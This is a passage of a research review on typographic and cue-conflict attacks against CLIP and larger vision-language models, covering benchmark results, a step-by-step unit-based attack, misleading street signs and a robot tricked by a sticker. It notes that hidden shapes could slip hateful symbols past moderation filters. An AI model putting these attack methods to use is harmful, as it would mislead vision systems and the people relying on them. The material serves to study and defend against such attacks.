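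The objection is partly right. Soon after OpenAI's demonstration, people experimenting with CLIP found that it made such errors much less often when the labels were more descriptive and could mention both the apple and the paper stuck to it. In *Language-biased image classification*, Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022) measured the effect systematically. They wrote each of 150 words across the middle of each of 274 pictures, in red letters with a white border, which gave 41,100 images. Twelve of the words named broad categories, such as "animal", and 138 named specific ones, such as "dog".

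The researchers then counted how often adding a word changed CLIP's answer. With the usual wording, "a photo of a" followed by the category, the specific words changed 74.0% of the answers when CLIP was choosing among those same 138 words. Wording that mentioned the writing, "a red word label over a picture of a", lowered the rate only to 66.2%. Wording that referred to the text instead of the picture raised it to as much as 88.2%. The wording can therefore direct CLIP towards the picture or the writing, but only to a limited extent.

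Quoting the actual word worked much better, cutting the rate to 34.9%, less than half the original figure. If a picture of a cat had "dog" written on it, every possible label began by describing the word "dog" in red, and only the name of the pictured object varied. This corresponds to giving CLIP the option "an apple with a label saying iPod".

Part of the remaining 34.9% may not come from CLIP choosing the written word. When the word on the picture was one of the twelve broad categories but CLIP could choose only among the 138 specific ones, 41.2% of its answers still changed. Some changed to a category related to the word, but others may have changed because the letters covered part of the object or made the picture unusual. Quoting the word in the label seems to lower the error rate to about this level, as expected if quoting cancels the direct match between the word and its own label.

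The objection doesn't excuse all of CLIP's errors, for two reasons. First, in the "meow" attack, CLIP answered "Siamese cat", which was neither pictured nor written, so a fuller description of the photograph would not include one. Second, the success rates Goh and colleagues measured on ImageNet came from a classifier fitted to labelled photographs, not one based on written labels. It had learned its categories from examples in which the right answer was always the object shown, so the wording of a question can't have misled it, yet the "trash" attack still fooled it 95.4% of the time.

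The objection applies more directly to SCAM, where the two labels name the object and the word, both of which are in the scene. A low score there shows that the usual way of classifying with CLIP gives the wrong result for someone who wants to know what the object is, but it doesn't prove that the encoder has lost the information about the object. Quoting the word in advance isn't a practical remedy by itself, since the user would need to know what the note says.

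### People slow down, CLIP errs

Conflicting words also interfere with human perception. In the Stroop task, people see a colour word printed in a different colour, such as "blue" in red ink, and name the ink colour. In a related task, picture-word interference, people name a picture that has a word written over it. They answer fastest when the word is the picture's name, as *An information-theoretic account of semantic interference in word production* (2020) explains. An unrelated word slows them down, and a word for something similar slows them down more.

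Matching words help CLIP and conflicting words hinder it, as they do people, but they affect its accuracy instead of its speed. Fort's correct labels removed every error, and misleading labels produce new ones. CLIP made many errors when Goh and colleagues gave it the Stroop task, and Arias and colleagues later found the same for colour names. People also make more errors on these tasks, but mostly they take longer. CLIP can't take longer because it performs the same fixed calculation on every picture.

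A person who hesitates over a mislabelled apple still knows it is an apple, and can usually ignore the word because the task is to name the fruit. CLIP's vision encoder produces one embedding of the image without being given a task. That embedding has to be used for every question, and it is compared with the candidate labels only afterwards.

Lemesle and colleagues also tested whether interference in CLIP depends on meaning, as it does in people. Psychologists usually explain the human effect by saying that words and pictures activate the same mental representation. If CLIP works in the same way, a word related to the picture should change its answer more often than an unrelated one. However, the words that changed CLIP's answer were no closer to the original answer in meaning or spelling than the words that didn't.

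Lemesle and colleagues also compared the embeddings of 156 pictures before and after adding a word. Writing the same word on all the pictures made their embeddings more alike, but the pictures still fell into the same groups, such as faces and animals. Writing "animal" had much the same effect as writing "person", and neither word had a particular effect on pictures of its own category. They concluded that CLIP represents written words separately from pictures. If that is right, it counts against the third premise of OpenAI's argument.

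However, shared features could produce the same results. Suppose that a picture contributes v to the embedding and a written word adds w to it. Let a be the embedding of the object's label and b that of the word's label. Ignoring the scaling to length one, CLIP picks the written word when

w · (b − a) > v · (a − b)

The left side is the word's advantage for its own label, and the right side is the picture's advantage for the object's label. If the two labels are close in meaning, like "cat" and "dog", then a and b are close together and both sides shrink, but which side is larger may not change. A related word would then be no more likely than an unrelated one to change the model's prediction, even if w pointed in the same direction as a picture of a dog.

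Closeness in meaning would still matter for people, because a small difference between two candidates can slow a decision without changing its outcome. The human experiments measure this delay, which CLIP does not have. The lack of an effect of meaning on CLIP's errors is therefore compatible with either shared or separate features. However, Lemesle and colleagues found that words changed CLIP's answer more often when it was initially less confident about the picture.

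## Contradictory cues without words

Misleading labels work because CLIP can read, but OpenAI's claim was about abstraction in general. OpenAI also expected attacks to take "a more subtle, less conspicuous form", because CLIP may oversimplify common patterns and so overgeneralise. If so, a symbol, logo or unrelated object should sometimes mislead the model much as a word does. Researchers can test this with cue conflicts, which are images where two sources of evidence point to different categories.

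### Dollar signs and piggy banks

The clearest candidate is the finance unit, unit 1330 of RN50x4, which Goh and colleagues at OpenAI used to make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank. The unit responds to piggy banks and the string "$$$", but also to the words "price" and "cheap". When they wrote "$$$" on photographs, the model's answer changed to "piggy bank" 36.4% of the time.

A dollar sign is a symbolic cue, although Noever and Miller Noever call the signs "figurative money", which likens them to drawings. In this experiment the signs were also text, since the program wrote them on the photographs just as it wrote "trash" and "meow", so the result isn't evidence that icons mislead CLIP. Pictures of coins or banknotes would be a better test, because they suggest money without using characters.

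Like "meow", the dollar signs trigger a category without naming it. They are linked to a piggy bank only through money, and the finance unit responds to both dollar signs and piggy banks, as expected if pictures and symbols share features. But the string may also activate other units, so the finance unit may account for only part of the effect.

### Logos and other single examples

Noever and Miller Noever also showed several versions of the Hawaiian Airlines logo to CLIP and to ResNeXt, an image classifier that can't read. When the logo included the airline's name, CLIP chose a category related to planes, although the design contained no plane. Without the name, CLIP didn't even recognise the flower in the design. When only the logo's colours changed, both models switched to unrelated categories, such as "sea anemone" and "web site".

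In this example the writing conveyed most of the meaning, and the picture was less effective without it. The colour changes also affected ResNeXt, so features shared between pictures and words can't fully explain those errors. Another logo, the golden arches of McDonald's, could lead CLIP to answer "pizza", apparently through an association with fast food. But the arches are also a letter M, so this cue isn't purely pictorial either.

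Some of the wordless errors have simpler explanations. CLIP labelled the singer Meat Loaf as "meat loaf", the ImageNet category for the dish. It may have recognised him and chosen the label that matched his name. Tilting a picture of a horizontal bar by 45 degrees changed CLIP's answer to "ladle", which suggests the model is sensitive to orientation.

These are demonstrations on individual pictures, like the same researchers' misleading labels, so there is no rate to compare with the 36.4% for dollar signs. Noever and Miller Noever suggest that an emblem such as the Qantas kangaroo could keep a model like CLIP from recognising an aeroplane. Testing this would require many photographs of aircraft, with and without the emblem.

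### Objects that share a unit

Gandelsman and colleagues measured success rates for their attack that uses no written words. It exploits units that help represent several unrelated concepts. If one unit helps represent both dogs and elephants, adding an elephant to a picture of a cat might make CLIP more likely to label the picture "dog".

To find such overlaps, the researchers approximated each unit's effect on CLIP's output by a single direction r in embedding space. The embeddings of words lie in the same space, so they could write the direction for unit n as a weighted sum of word embeddings tⱼ:

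rₙ ≈ Σⱼ γ(j,n) tⱼ

The weight γ(j,n) is zero for most words. For one unit, the words with the largest weights included "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet".

The attack then has four steps:

1. Choose a pair of categories, such as cat and dog. If a is the embedding of the right label and b that of the wrong one, the direction v = b − a leads from the right answer to the wrong one.
2. Select the 100 units whose directions line up most closely with v, whether they point the same way or the opposite way.
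3. Score each of 30,000 common words by adding up its weights in those units, with each weight multiplied by how far the unit moves the embedding along v. The score is wⱼ = Σₙ γ(j,n) (v · rₙ).
4. Give the 25 highest-scoring words to a language model, which describes scenes containing the right object and some of the things those words name. An image generator then turns the descriptions into pictures.

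The researchers removed synonyms of the wrong category from the word list. They also checked the pictures by hand, discarding any that showed an object from the wrong category or lacked one from the right category. CLIP then had to choose between the two labels.

The table gives the number of pictures out of 100 that fooled CLIP, averaged over three runs. For comparison, the researchers repeated the process with 100 random units and with words chosen only because their embeddings were close to v.

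| Pictured object | Wrong label | Selected units | Words close to v | Random units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Deer | 22.7 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Bird | Frog | 8.0 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Ship | Automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Ship | Truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Horse | Automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The average success rate across the five pairs is 9.7% for the selected units, 2.1% for words close to v and 0.6% for random units. Most of the pictures did not fool CLIP, and the result for dogs and deer raises the average considerably. The bird pictures are weaker evidence than the others, because their results varied between runs by more than the gap between the selected units and words close to v. Still, knowing which concepts share units clearly helped to find misleading objects. In the examples the researchers examined, the added objects contributed more to the wrong label than any other part of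 the picture.

The units behind these errors respond to different things, such as yachts and convertibles, whereas the Spider-Man unit responds to different depictions of one thing. A network can have units of the first kind without recognising drawings at all. Goh and colleagues mention a unit in Inception v1, the older network trained on ImageNet, that responds to both cat heads and cars. So an attack like this doesn't depend on the abstraction that OpenAI had in mind.

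### Shape against texture

An object's shape and texture normally indicate the same category. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues built a test with images in which the two conflict. One image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. A model that answers "cat" has relied on shape, and one that answers "elephant" has relied on texture.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how a style-transfer program makes each test image from two photographs, one for the shape and one for the texture. The program measures which visual patterns tend to occur together in the texture photograph, wherever they appear, and redraws the shape photograph to match. The test contains 1,280 such images in 16 categories, made from 160 shape photographs and 48 texture photographs. Researchers leave out 80 of the images because both cues belong to the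 same category.

The score is called shape bias:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

Here N_shape is the number of images that the model labels by shape, and N_texture is the number that it labels by texture. Other answers don't count, so a model that gives 300 shape answers, 200 texture answers and 700 answers that match neither has a shape bias of 60%.

Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, report these results:

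| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 22% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | about 60% |
| Large vision-language models, multiple-choice questions | 52.9% to 73.8% |
| People | 96% |

Large vision-language models are language models that receive images through a vision encoder, often CLIP's. Gavrikov and colleagues compared eleven of these models with their own encoders and found that shape bias differed by −9.5 to +7.4 points. The language model therefore adjusts a preference already in the encoder. Prompts that favoured either shape or texture moved the shape bias to as low as 49% and as high as 72%. People can't fully ignore shape on request either; in the original study, those told to identify the texture still went by shape about 70% of the time.

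### What the score leaves out

Recent work casts doubt on these percentages. Kim and colleagues point out that a model with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers has the same 80% shape bias as one with 80% and 20%, even though the first model can hardly recognise anything in the test.

The score also depends on which labels the networks can choose from. When networks trained on ImageNet could choose from all their categories, they named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, on average. When they were limited to preselected categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. From these averages, the formula gives shape biases of 16% and 40% for the same networks and images.

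The images themselves are often unclear. In some, one cue hides the other, as when an elephant's skin makes the shape of a keyboard unrecognisable. Kim and colleagues asked people to name the textures, and their answers agreed at only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes a version of the test that removes the misleading texture from the background but leaves the shape unchanged. This raised the shape bias of ordinary networks as much as training them on stylised images did. A higher shape-bias score can therefore result from less competing texture, without any improvement in shape recognition.

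Kim and colleagues built a replacement with 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten categories, such as clocks and hourglasses, are easy to recognise by shape, and the other ten, such as strawberries and brain coral, by texture. They measured how well a model recognises each kind of cue using the position of the correct label in the model's ranking of all its categories:

sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1/rᵢ

N is the number of images, and rᵢ is the correct label's rank for image i. An image contributes 1 if the correct label ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on. The preference for texture is the sensitivity to texture divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

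A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old test and 0.49, almost evenly balanced, on the new one. The old test measures which cue a model follows when the cues conflict, while the new one measures how well it recognises clear examples of each. Still, the result suggests that part of the well-known preference for texture came from how researchers made the old test's images.

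Kim and colleagues tested three OpenCLIP encoders. All three preferred shape on the new test, but only one showed a statistically significant preference on the old test. The three DINOv2 encoders preferred shape on both tests. DINOv2 learned from images alone, so a model can prefer shape without training on captions or having units that respond to written names.

*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) also reports a shift to shape, after training modelled on how human vision develops. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), adding guidance from language during training moved vision encoders from texture towards shape on images with conflicting cues. Captions may therefore strengthen CLIP's preference for shape, but they are only one possible cause.

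### What a preference for shape costs

A preference for shape should help a model recognize sketches, because a line drawing of a cat keeps the outline and leaves out the fur. This fits CLIP's large advantage over a ResNet on renditions, although the drawings in CLIP's training data also contribute to it.

A model that goes by shape can be misled by an outline even when the surface gives correct evidence, so it may call a cat-shaped cake a cat. By the usual score, people are much more prone to this error than CLIP. But a person can also say that the cat is made of cake, whereas CLIP has to pick one of the labels it is given.

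Shape is also a poor guide when different objects have similar outlines. Kim and colleagues give the example of an iPod and a comic book, which are both rectangular but differ in their smaller parts. Among the networks they compared, those that were better at recognising both shape and texture tended to be more accurate on ImageNet. A model that ignored texture would therefore probably be worse at recognising photographs.

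These drawbacks come from how a model weights two kinds of visual evidence. They would arise even if the model had separate features for photographs and drawings, as long as both sets relied on outlines.

### Shapes hidden in scenes

CLIP needs examples of a style to recognise it well, so it should have trouble with forms of depiction that are rare on the web. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Hemmat, Davies and colleagues, 2024) tested one such form with its benchmark, IllusionBench, which contains scenes whose parts together make up a second object, such as village buildings that form the shape of an animal.

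To make each image, the researchers gave an image generator a description of a scene and a black-and-white picture of a shape. The generator arranged the scene to follow the shape. The researchers used eleven kinds of scene, including an ocean, a forest and Times Square. The benchmark has 6,864 images of everyday objects, 5,577 of brand logos and 20,064 based on emojis from six broad groups, such as animals.

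Sixty people labelled samples of the images and identified 95.6% to 97.2% of the hidden shapes, depending on the set. Most of the fourteen vision-language models identified only 10% to 30%, even though each model could recognise the shapes when they were shown alone. Almost all the models named the scene more often than the shape. OpenAI's GPT-4o found the most shapes in all three sets.

Hemmat and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of figures directly. The people had read an explanation of the task and seen labelled examples, while the models had only the prompt. But giving the models a few examples in the prompt didn't help them much, so a lack of instructions probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The models also date from 2024, so their scores don't show how well current systems would do.

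The researchers tested CLIP separately on the everyday objects, giving it 16 possible answers. Without extra training, it did very badly on every kind of scene except museums. In some of the museum pictures, the generator had turned the hidden object into a sculpture. CLIP could recognise an object in a familiar form like this, but usually not when other things formed its shape.

They then trained CLIP on five kinds of scene and tested it on six others. A classifier fitted to CLIP's existing embeddings reached 22.4% accuracy, compared with about 6% for random guessing. Retraining the whole encoder raised accuracy to 73.0%. The original embeddings therefore contained little usable information about the hidden shapes, but the encoder could learn to extract that information, even from new kinds of scene.

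Hemmat and colleagues warn that this failure could let someone get a hateful symbol past an automatic moderation filter by hiding it in an innocent-looking scene, where people would still see it. This is the reverse of a typographic attack, because the model fails to detect a cue that people notice.

### Two pictures in one image

Newer models still differ from people when an image combines coarse and fine detail. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) merged the blurred forms of one photograph with the fine detail of another and asked which object the result showed. People chose the blurred object 79.5% of the time. The models tested, from the Qwen, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4 families, each did so at most 61.0% of the time. The test isn't another measure of shape bias, because fine detail includes sharp outlines as well as texture.

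The same study included a simpler conflict between two ordinary photographs placed side by side. Gemma-4-12B named the object on the left 72.2% of the time, compared with 51.2% for people. Features shared across depictions can't explain that preference, since both objects appeared in photographs.

When the question mentioned the left or right half, the model almost always named the correct object. It had recognised both objects, but the original question didn't specify which to report. For the merged photographs, prompts that asked for the coarse or fine detail worked much less well, producing the requested answer 48% to 68% of the time in the four models tested this way. Simple classifiers fitted to the models' internal activations also had trouble identifying the two objects, so the difficulty lies partly in what the models extract from the image.

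These results distinguish errors that can look alike. The piggy bank error best fits OpenAI's explanation, because one unit responds to both an object and a symbol associated with it, although that symbol is still text. The attack by Gandelsman and colleagues also depends on shared units, but those units respond to unrelated objects. A preference for shape can develop without captions. The failures on hidden shapes suggest too little abstraction, because a model whose features responded to an object in every form would find the animal hidden in the village.

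## Larger vision-language models and robots

CLIP can only rank the labels a user supplies, but a large vision-language model answers in text, so it could report that an apple has a misleading note stuck to it. Many of these models still process images with CLIP or a closely related model. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) name LLaVA, Qwen-VL and InternVL as examples in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*.

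### From patches to an answer

Larger vision-language models usually have three parts. A vision encoder produces an embedding for each patch of the image. A small network converts these embeddings into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted embeddings together with the question and writes its answer.

Large models often use all these patch embeddings instead of the single embedding that CLIP uses for zero-shot classification, as Liu and colleagues explain. For example, OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336 takes pictures 336 pixels wide and cuts them into 14-pixel patches, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 embeddings.

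With this design, a language model can either correct the encoder's errors or repeat them. A sticky note with the word "taxi" on it covers only some of the patches in a photograph of a clock, and the others may still contain information about the clock. But the encoder's attention heads move information between patches before the language model receives any of it, without access to the question. If the word displaces information about the clock at that stage, the language model can't recover that information. If the information survives, the language model may still give the word more weight.

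### How large models did on SCAM

Westerhoff and colleagues also tested twelve large models on SCAM's photographs of objects with handwritten notes. They asked each model what the photograph showed, offering the object and the written word as options (a) and (b). The table gives accuracy in percent. The number in a model's name is its approximate size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Word covered | Word visible | Points lost |
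|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Llama3 8B | 98.1 | 39.5 | 58.6 |
| LLaVA 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 | 39.1 |
| LLaVA 13B | 98.9 | 58.0 | 40.9 |
| LLaVA 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 | 14.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2 | 58.1 | 39.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 | 47.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9 | 71.0 | 27.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2 | 88.1 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4 | 84.7 | 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 8.2 |
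| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 2.7 |

These models are old by late-2026 standards. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025.

Handwritten words fooled the average large model on about 325 of the 1,162 photographs, and the same words in a computer font fooled it on about 297. But the computer font was clearly more effective against the encoders tested on their own. Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question made little difference.

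### What the LLaVA models show

All four LLaVA models are built on ViT-L-14-336. On its own, that encoder chose the object over the written word only 33.9% of the time, while LLaVA 34B did so 84.9% of the time. The encoder's test compares embeddings and LLaVA's uses a multiple-choice question, but the 51-point gap is hard to explain unless the encoder's output still contains information about most of the objects.

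This limits the fourth premise of OpenAI's argument, that a classifier relying on shared features can't distinguish which kind of cue activated them. The premise may hold for a classifier that has only CLIP's single embedding, but a model that receives an embedding for every patch has more information about the cues, because the object and the note occupy different parts of the picture.

Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that a larger language model can compensate for a weak encoder, but the evidence for size is mixed. Going from 7B to 13B parameters didn't improve LLaVA, and the improvement at 34B came with a language model from a different family, Yi instead of Vicuna. Gemma 3 12B did worse than the 4B version, and Llama 3.2 Vision did worse than LLaVA 34B, though it is more than twice as large. The comparison shows that the language model matters a great deal, but not that its size is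 the reason.

Poor reading also doesn't explain why LLaVA 34B was better than the smaller LLaVA models at answering with the object. It scored higher than they did on three standard tests of reading text in images, so it could read the notes at least as well.

A sturdier encoder did not make LLaVA 1.5 7B more resistant to the notes, which suggests that large models don't simply inherit their encoder's weakness. Westerhoff and colleagues trained a version of the model with an encoder that loses only 25 points to the notes when tested alone, compared with 65 for OpenAI's. With the words visible, the new version scored 45.5% and the original scored 54.7%. The new version also did worse with the words covered, so the notes lowered the two versions' scores by similar amounts, 44 and 42 points.

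The researchers tried only one small language model and didn't tune the training for the new encoder, so the result is preliminary. It may also reflect what the encoder test measures, since an encoder could exclude written text from its single summary embedding and still leave plenty of it in the patch embeddings that LLaVA uses.

There is some evidence that the encoder contributes to the problem. When Liu and colleagues disabled text-focused attention heads in the encoders of seven newer models, average accuracy on pictures with misleading text rose, but by at most 1.7 points.

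### Text that fits the scene

In *SceneTAP*, Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024) used a language model to choose the wording and position of misleading text so that it would look natural in its surroundings, unlike a sticky note with an unrelated word on it. According to *Not What You Asked For*, such text also misled leading models when the researchers placed it in real settings.

Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, tested four models on this kind of text, on SCAM's handwritten notes, and on misleading text that a vision-language model had written to suit each picture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

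| Model | SCAM, handwritten | SceneTAP | Model-written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.1 | 86.8 | 54.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 92.9 | 72.3 | 11.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.7 | 71.9 | 17.1 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 78.7 | 59.3 | 4.5 |

GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap commercial model, makes few errors on SCAM, but the model-written text still misled it on almost half the questions. The three sets also use different questions, so not every error is due to the text. On a sample of 600 pictures split equally among the three sets, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision averaged 88.9% accuracy without misleading text and 57.1% with it.

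Lu and colleagues used the same sample to check whether the models were responding to the meaning of the words or just to clutter. Blurring the text, rotating it or changing its appearance in other ways raised average accuracy only to 64.6%. Removing the text, or replacing it with something without the misleading meaning, raised accuracy to 86.6%, almost as high as on the original pictures.

A second experiment varied what the replacement text said. When the text offered a possible answer to the question, accuracy was 10 to 12 points higher if the picture supported that answer than if it didn't. When the text was unrelated to the question, whether it matched the picture made little difference. These models seem to use the question to select which writing matters. This helps with irrelevant signs but doesn't protect the models from writing that gives a false answer.

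### Street signs and newer models

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIGNPOST-Bench*, asked 20 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate where outdoor photographs, most of them street scenes, were taken. The researchers used an image-editing program to make four altered versions of each of 5,111 scenes. In one version, they removed the chosen signs. In the others, they replaced the signs with text plausible for the area, unrelated text, or the name of a place elsewhere in the world.

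With the original signs, the median error was 282 km. With false place names, it was 1,347 km. The fivefold increase has two causes, because the edit removes a helpful sign as well as adding a misleading one. The benchmark's accuracy score separates them. For a guess d kilometres from the true location, it is

score = 100 · exp(−d / 200)

A perfect guess scores 100, and a guess 138 km away scores 50. The models averaged 47.1 with the original signs. Removing the signs lowered the average by 9.4 points to 37.7, and adding false ones lowered it by another 7.8 points to 29.9.

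The false names also moved guesses towards the places they named. In the 1,732 scenes where the researchers could find the named place on a map, between 6.5% and 20.1% of guesses fell within 50 km of it, depending on the model. The figure was 8.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 13.8% for GPT-5.4. Every model's guesses moved closer to the false location on average. For some models, fewer than half of the guesses moved closer, so much of the average shift came from a minority that moved a long way.

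Following a sign can be reasonable, since a place name on a street is usually good evidence of location, and a person might trust it too. Genuine signs can also mislead, as in Holland, Michigan, where the name suggests the Netherlands. The benchmark therefore measures how much models trust writing over architecture, roads and landscape, rather than whether they mistake a word for an object.

A bigger model didn't always handle the conflict better. The largest Qwen3-VL model scored four points higher than the 30B version on the original photographs, but 3.5 points lower with false place names. The test also required the models to give coordinates without reasoning first. Reasoning may not solve the problem, however. In *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) found that misleading text still influences GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 when they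 judge whether a picture is real, and that models able to answer with or without reasoning were usually more vulnerable when they reasoned.

GPT-4o's strong result on SCAM and the newer models' errors on street scenes may be compatible. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, argue that a model combines the evidence from text and images according to the strength of each and a bias towards one or the other. In a simple version of such a rule, with no prior preference between the answers, the model follows the text when

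b_text · e_text > b_image · e_image

Here e is the strength of the evidence and b is the weight that the model gives to its source. Suppose a model gives images a weight of 0.6 and text a weight of 0.4. Text with a strength of 4 then outweighs an image with a strength of 2, by 1.6 to 1.2, even though the model favours images. Barua and colleagues fitted a rule with two parameters and found that it predicted models' choices for combinations of degraded text and images that they hadn't used in the fitting.

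On this account, a clock in plain view outweighs the word "taxi", but a row of ordinary houses is such weak evidence of location that a written place name can outweigh it. The best models would then identify obvious objects correctly but could still be misled by text when the picture leaves the answer uncertain. The 2026 tests fit that pattern, though they also differ in other ways.

### Labels and instructions

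In all these tests, the model treats writing as information about the picture. The word "taxi" suggests that the object is a taxi, and a place name suggests a location. Lu and colleagues note that writing in an image can also act as an instruction that diverts a model from the user's task or gets around its safety training. CLIP does not take instructions, so its errors come from treating writing as information about the picture.

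### A robot that picks up the label

A robot can physically act on an error of the first kind. *Not What You Asked For*, published in May 2026, tested this in a simulated home with HomeRobot, an existing system that finds a named object, picks it up and carries it to a given place.

The standard HomeRobot identifies objects with a detector called DETIC, which the researchers describe as not vulnerable to written words. They therefore added CLIP, to represent robots that rely on encoders like it. DETIC still located and outlined each object, but CLIP compared a cropped picture of the object with the target's name. If the cosine similarity passed 0.28, the system marked the object as the target on a three-dimensional map of the home. The robot then went there and picked up whatever was at that position.

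The researchers printed the name of the object the robot was looking for, such as "cup", on a sticker and placed it where the robot would probably see it before the real object.

In the trials the researchers used to set the threshold, the real target scored between 0.28 and 0.30, and other objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25. A readable sticker scored about as high as the target. A higher threshold can't separate the two if their scores are the same.

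In 1,199 trials without stickers, the robot completed the whole task 10 times and failed only at the final placement 49 times. The researchers used only these 59 trials so that they could attribute any new error to the sticker. The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of them, or 67.8%. It took the sticker itself in 37 cases and a knife in front of the sticker in the other three. It delivered the wrong item to the destination in seven trials. In the 19 trials where the attack failed, the robot behaved as it had before, apparently because the angle or an obstruction kept CLIP from getting a clear view of the word.

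The 67.8% figure shows what can happen after CLIP makes a mistake, but it doesn't estimate how often household robots would fail. The researchers placed the sticker where it would be visible, used a simulation that simplified grasping, and created the vulnerability themselves by adding CLIP. However, they report misleading EmbCLIP, an existing navigation system built on CLIP, in the same way.

The paper proposes three remedies but tests none of them. A robot could confirm an object's identity from several viewpoints before storing it on the map, treat any crop that contains printed text as untrusted until a second check, or classify the object again just before grasping it. The first and third would catch an error caused by one bad view. They would probably do less against a clear sticker, which could mislead CLIP from several angles. In the successful attacks, the sticker was still in view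 when the robot reached for the object, so asking CLIP again might well have produced the same answer. The second remedy targets the text directly, but the check would have to let through objects that normally carry text, such as cereal boxes.

### Why better models don't settle it

The best models have largely overcome the problem for obvious objects with a stray word beside them. GPT-4o, for example, lost less than three points on SCAM. But many systems still use the encoder without a large language model to correct it. An image search engine can compute each picture's embedding once and compare it with every new query, which takes much less computation than putting each query and picture through a large model. Developers also still use CLIP to filter training data, as Nicolicioiu and colleagues report, and the image generator Kandinsky uses a CLIP encoder that scored 70.9% on SCAM. Some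 newer robot models, such as OpenVLA, have moved to SigLIP, whose encoders are generally less affected by such words but still make errors.

The strongest models also can't solve the problem by ignoring writing. A driving system has to read road signs without mistaking a pedestrian on a poster for a real person, and an assistant has to read labels, menus and forms. All 20 models that Li and colleagues tested located scenes more accurately with the original signs than without them.

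A useful model has to judge when text in an image is relevant and when to trust it. *Read or Ignore?* (2025) tests whether models can judge relevance by pairing versions of the same scene, one where the model needs the text to answer and one where it should ignore it. Neither recent large models nor the defences available at the time did well on both.

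## Two kinds of error and the case for a tradeoff

A sticky note can make a model change an answer it should have kept, and models also make the opposite mistake of keeping an answer they should have changed. Two papers written before CLIP's release examine both kinds of mistake, and the later one argues that training a network to avoid the first kind can make the second more common. OpenAI makes a similar claim about CLIP, that one property of the model is both a strength and a weakness.

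### Sensitivity and invariance

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define both kinds of error by comparing a model with an oracle, in practice a group of people. The oracle gives image x the label O(x), and the model gives it the label f(x). Both definitions start with an image x that the model labels correctly, so that f(x) = O(x), and a slightly altered version of it, x′.

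- In a sensitivity error, the model's label changes but the right one doesn't: f(x′) ≠ f(x), while O(x′) = O(x).
- In an invariance error, the right label changes but the model's doesn't: O(x′) ≠ O(x), while f(x′) = f(x). People must still be able to label x′, so scribbling over a picture until nobody can recognise it doesn't count.

"Slightly" means that the distance between the two images, usually calculated from their pixels, is at most some limit ε. Researchers who study sensitivity errors usually don't ask people to label the altered image. They assume that a change within ε can't alter the right label, but Tramèr and colleagues dispute that assumption.

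A sticky note changes far too many pixels to fit under such a limit. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues had already defined the two errors without a limit in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). They point out that the same image can then count as either error, depending on which image it is compared with.

When CLIP labelled the apple with the "iPod" note as an iPod, it made an error that fits both categories. It is a sensitivity error compared with the same apple without the note, because the fruit is unchanged but the answer is different. If the comparison is instead with a real iPod that has the same note on it, the object has changed and the answer hasn't, which makes it an invariance error. Tests such as SCAM make the first comparison by covering the word, so a misleading label normally counts as a sensitivity error. The second description is also accurate,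 because once the note is there, the answer depends too little on the object.

### How much a classifier can ignore

Jacobsen and colleagues showed that an image can change completely without changing a classifier's output. They built a network that can run backwards, so it keeps all the information in an image. For ImageNet, 1,000 of its final numbers are category scores, and the rest don't affect the classification. The network was about as accurate as ordinary ones of the time.

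The researchers combined the 1,000 scores from one photograph with the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to produce a new picture. It looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same scores as the first. A similar attack on a ResNet-152, an ordinary network that can't run backwards, produced nearly the same scores for pictures of different things.

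Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard training loss, which rewards a network for finding features that predict the label. Once a few features predict it well, the network gains little by using the others. To demonstrate this, they added a single pixel to each picture in a set of handwritten digits and used its position to encode the digit. A ResNet trained on these pictures made no errors when the pixel was present, but got 73.8% of the digits wrong when it was removed.

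They also proposed a loss that penalises a network for leaving information about the category in the numbers it ignores. This loss lowered their reversible network's error rate on images without the pixel from 57.1% to 34.7%.

A word that appears in both the picture and its caption can work like the extra pixel. Learning to read can therefore cause invariance errors too, if it leaves little training pressure to learn what the object looks like.

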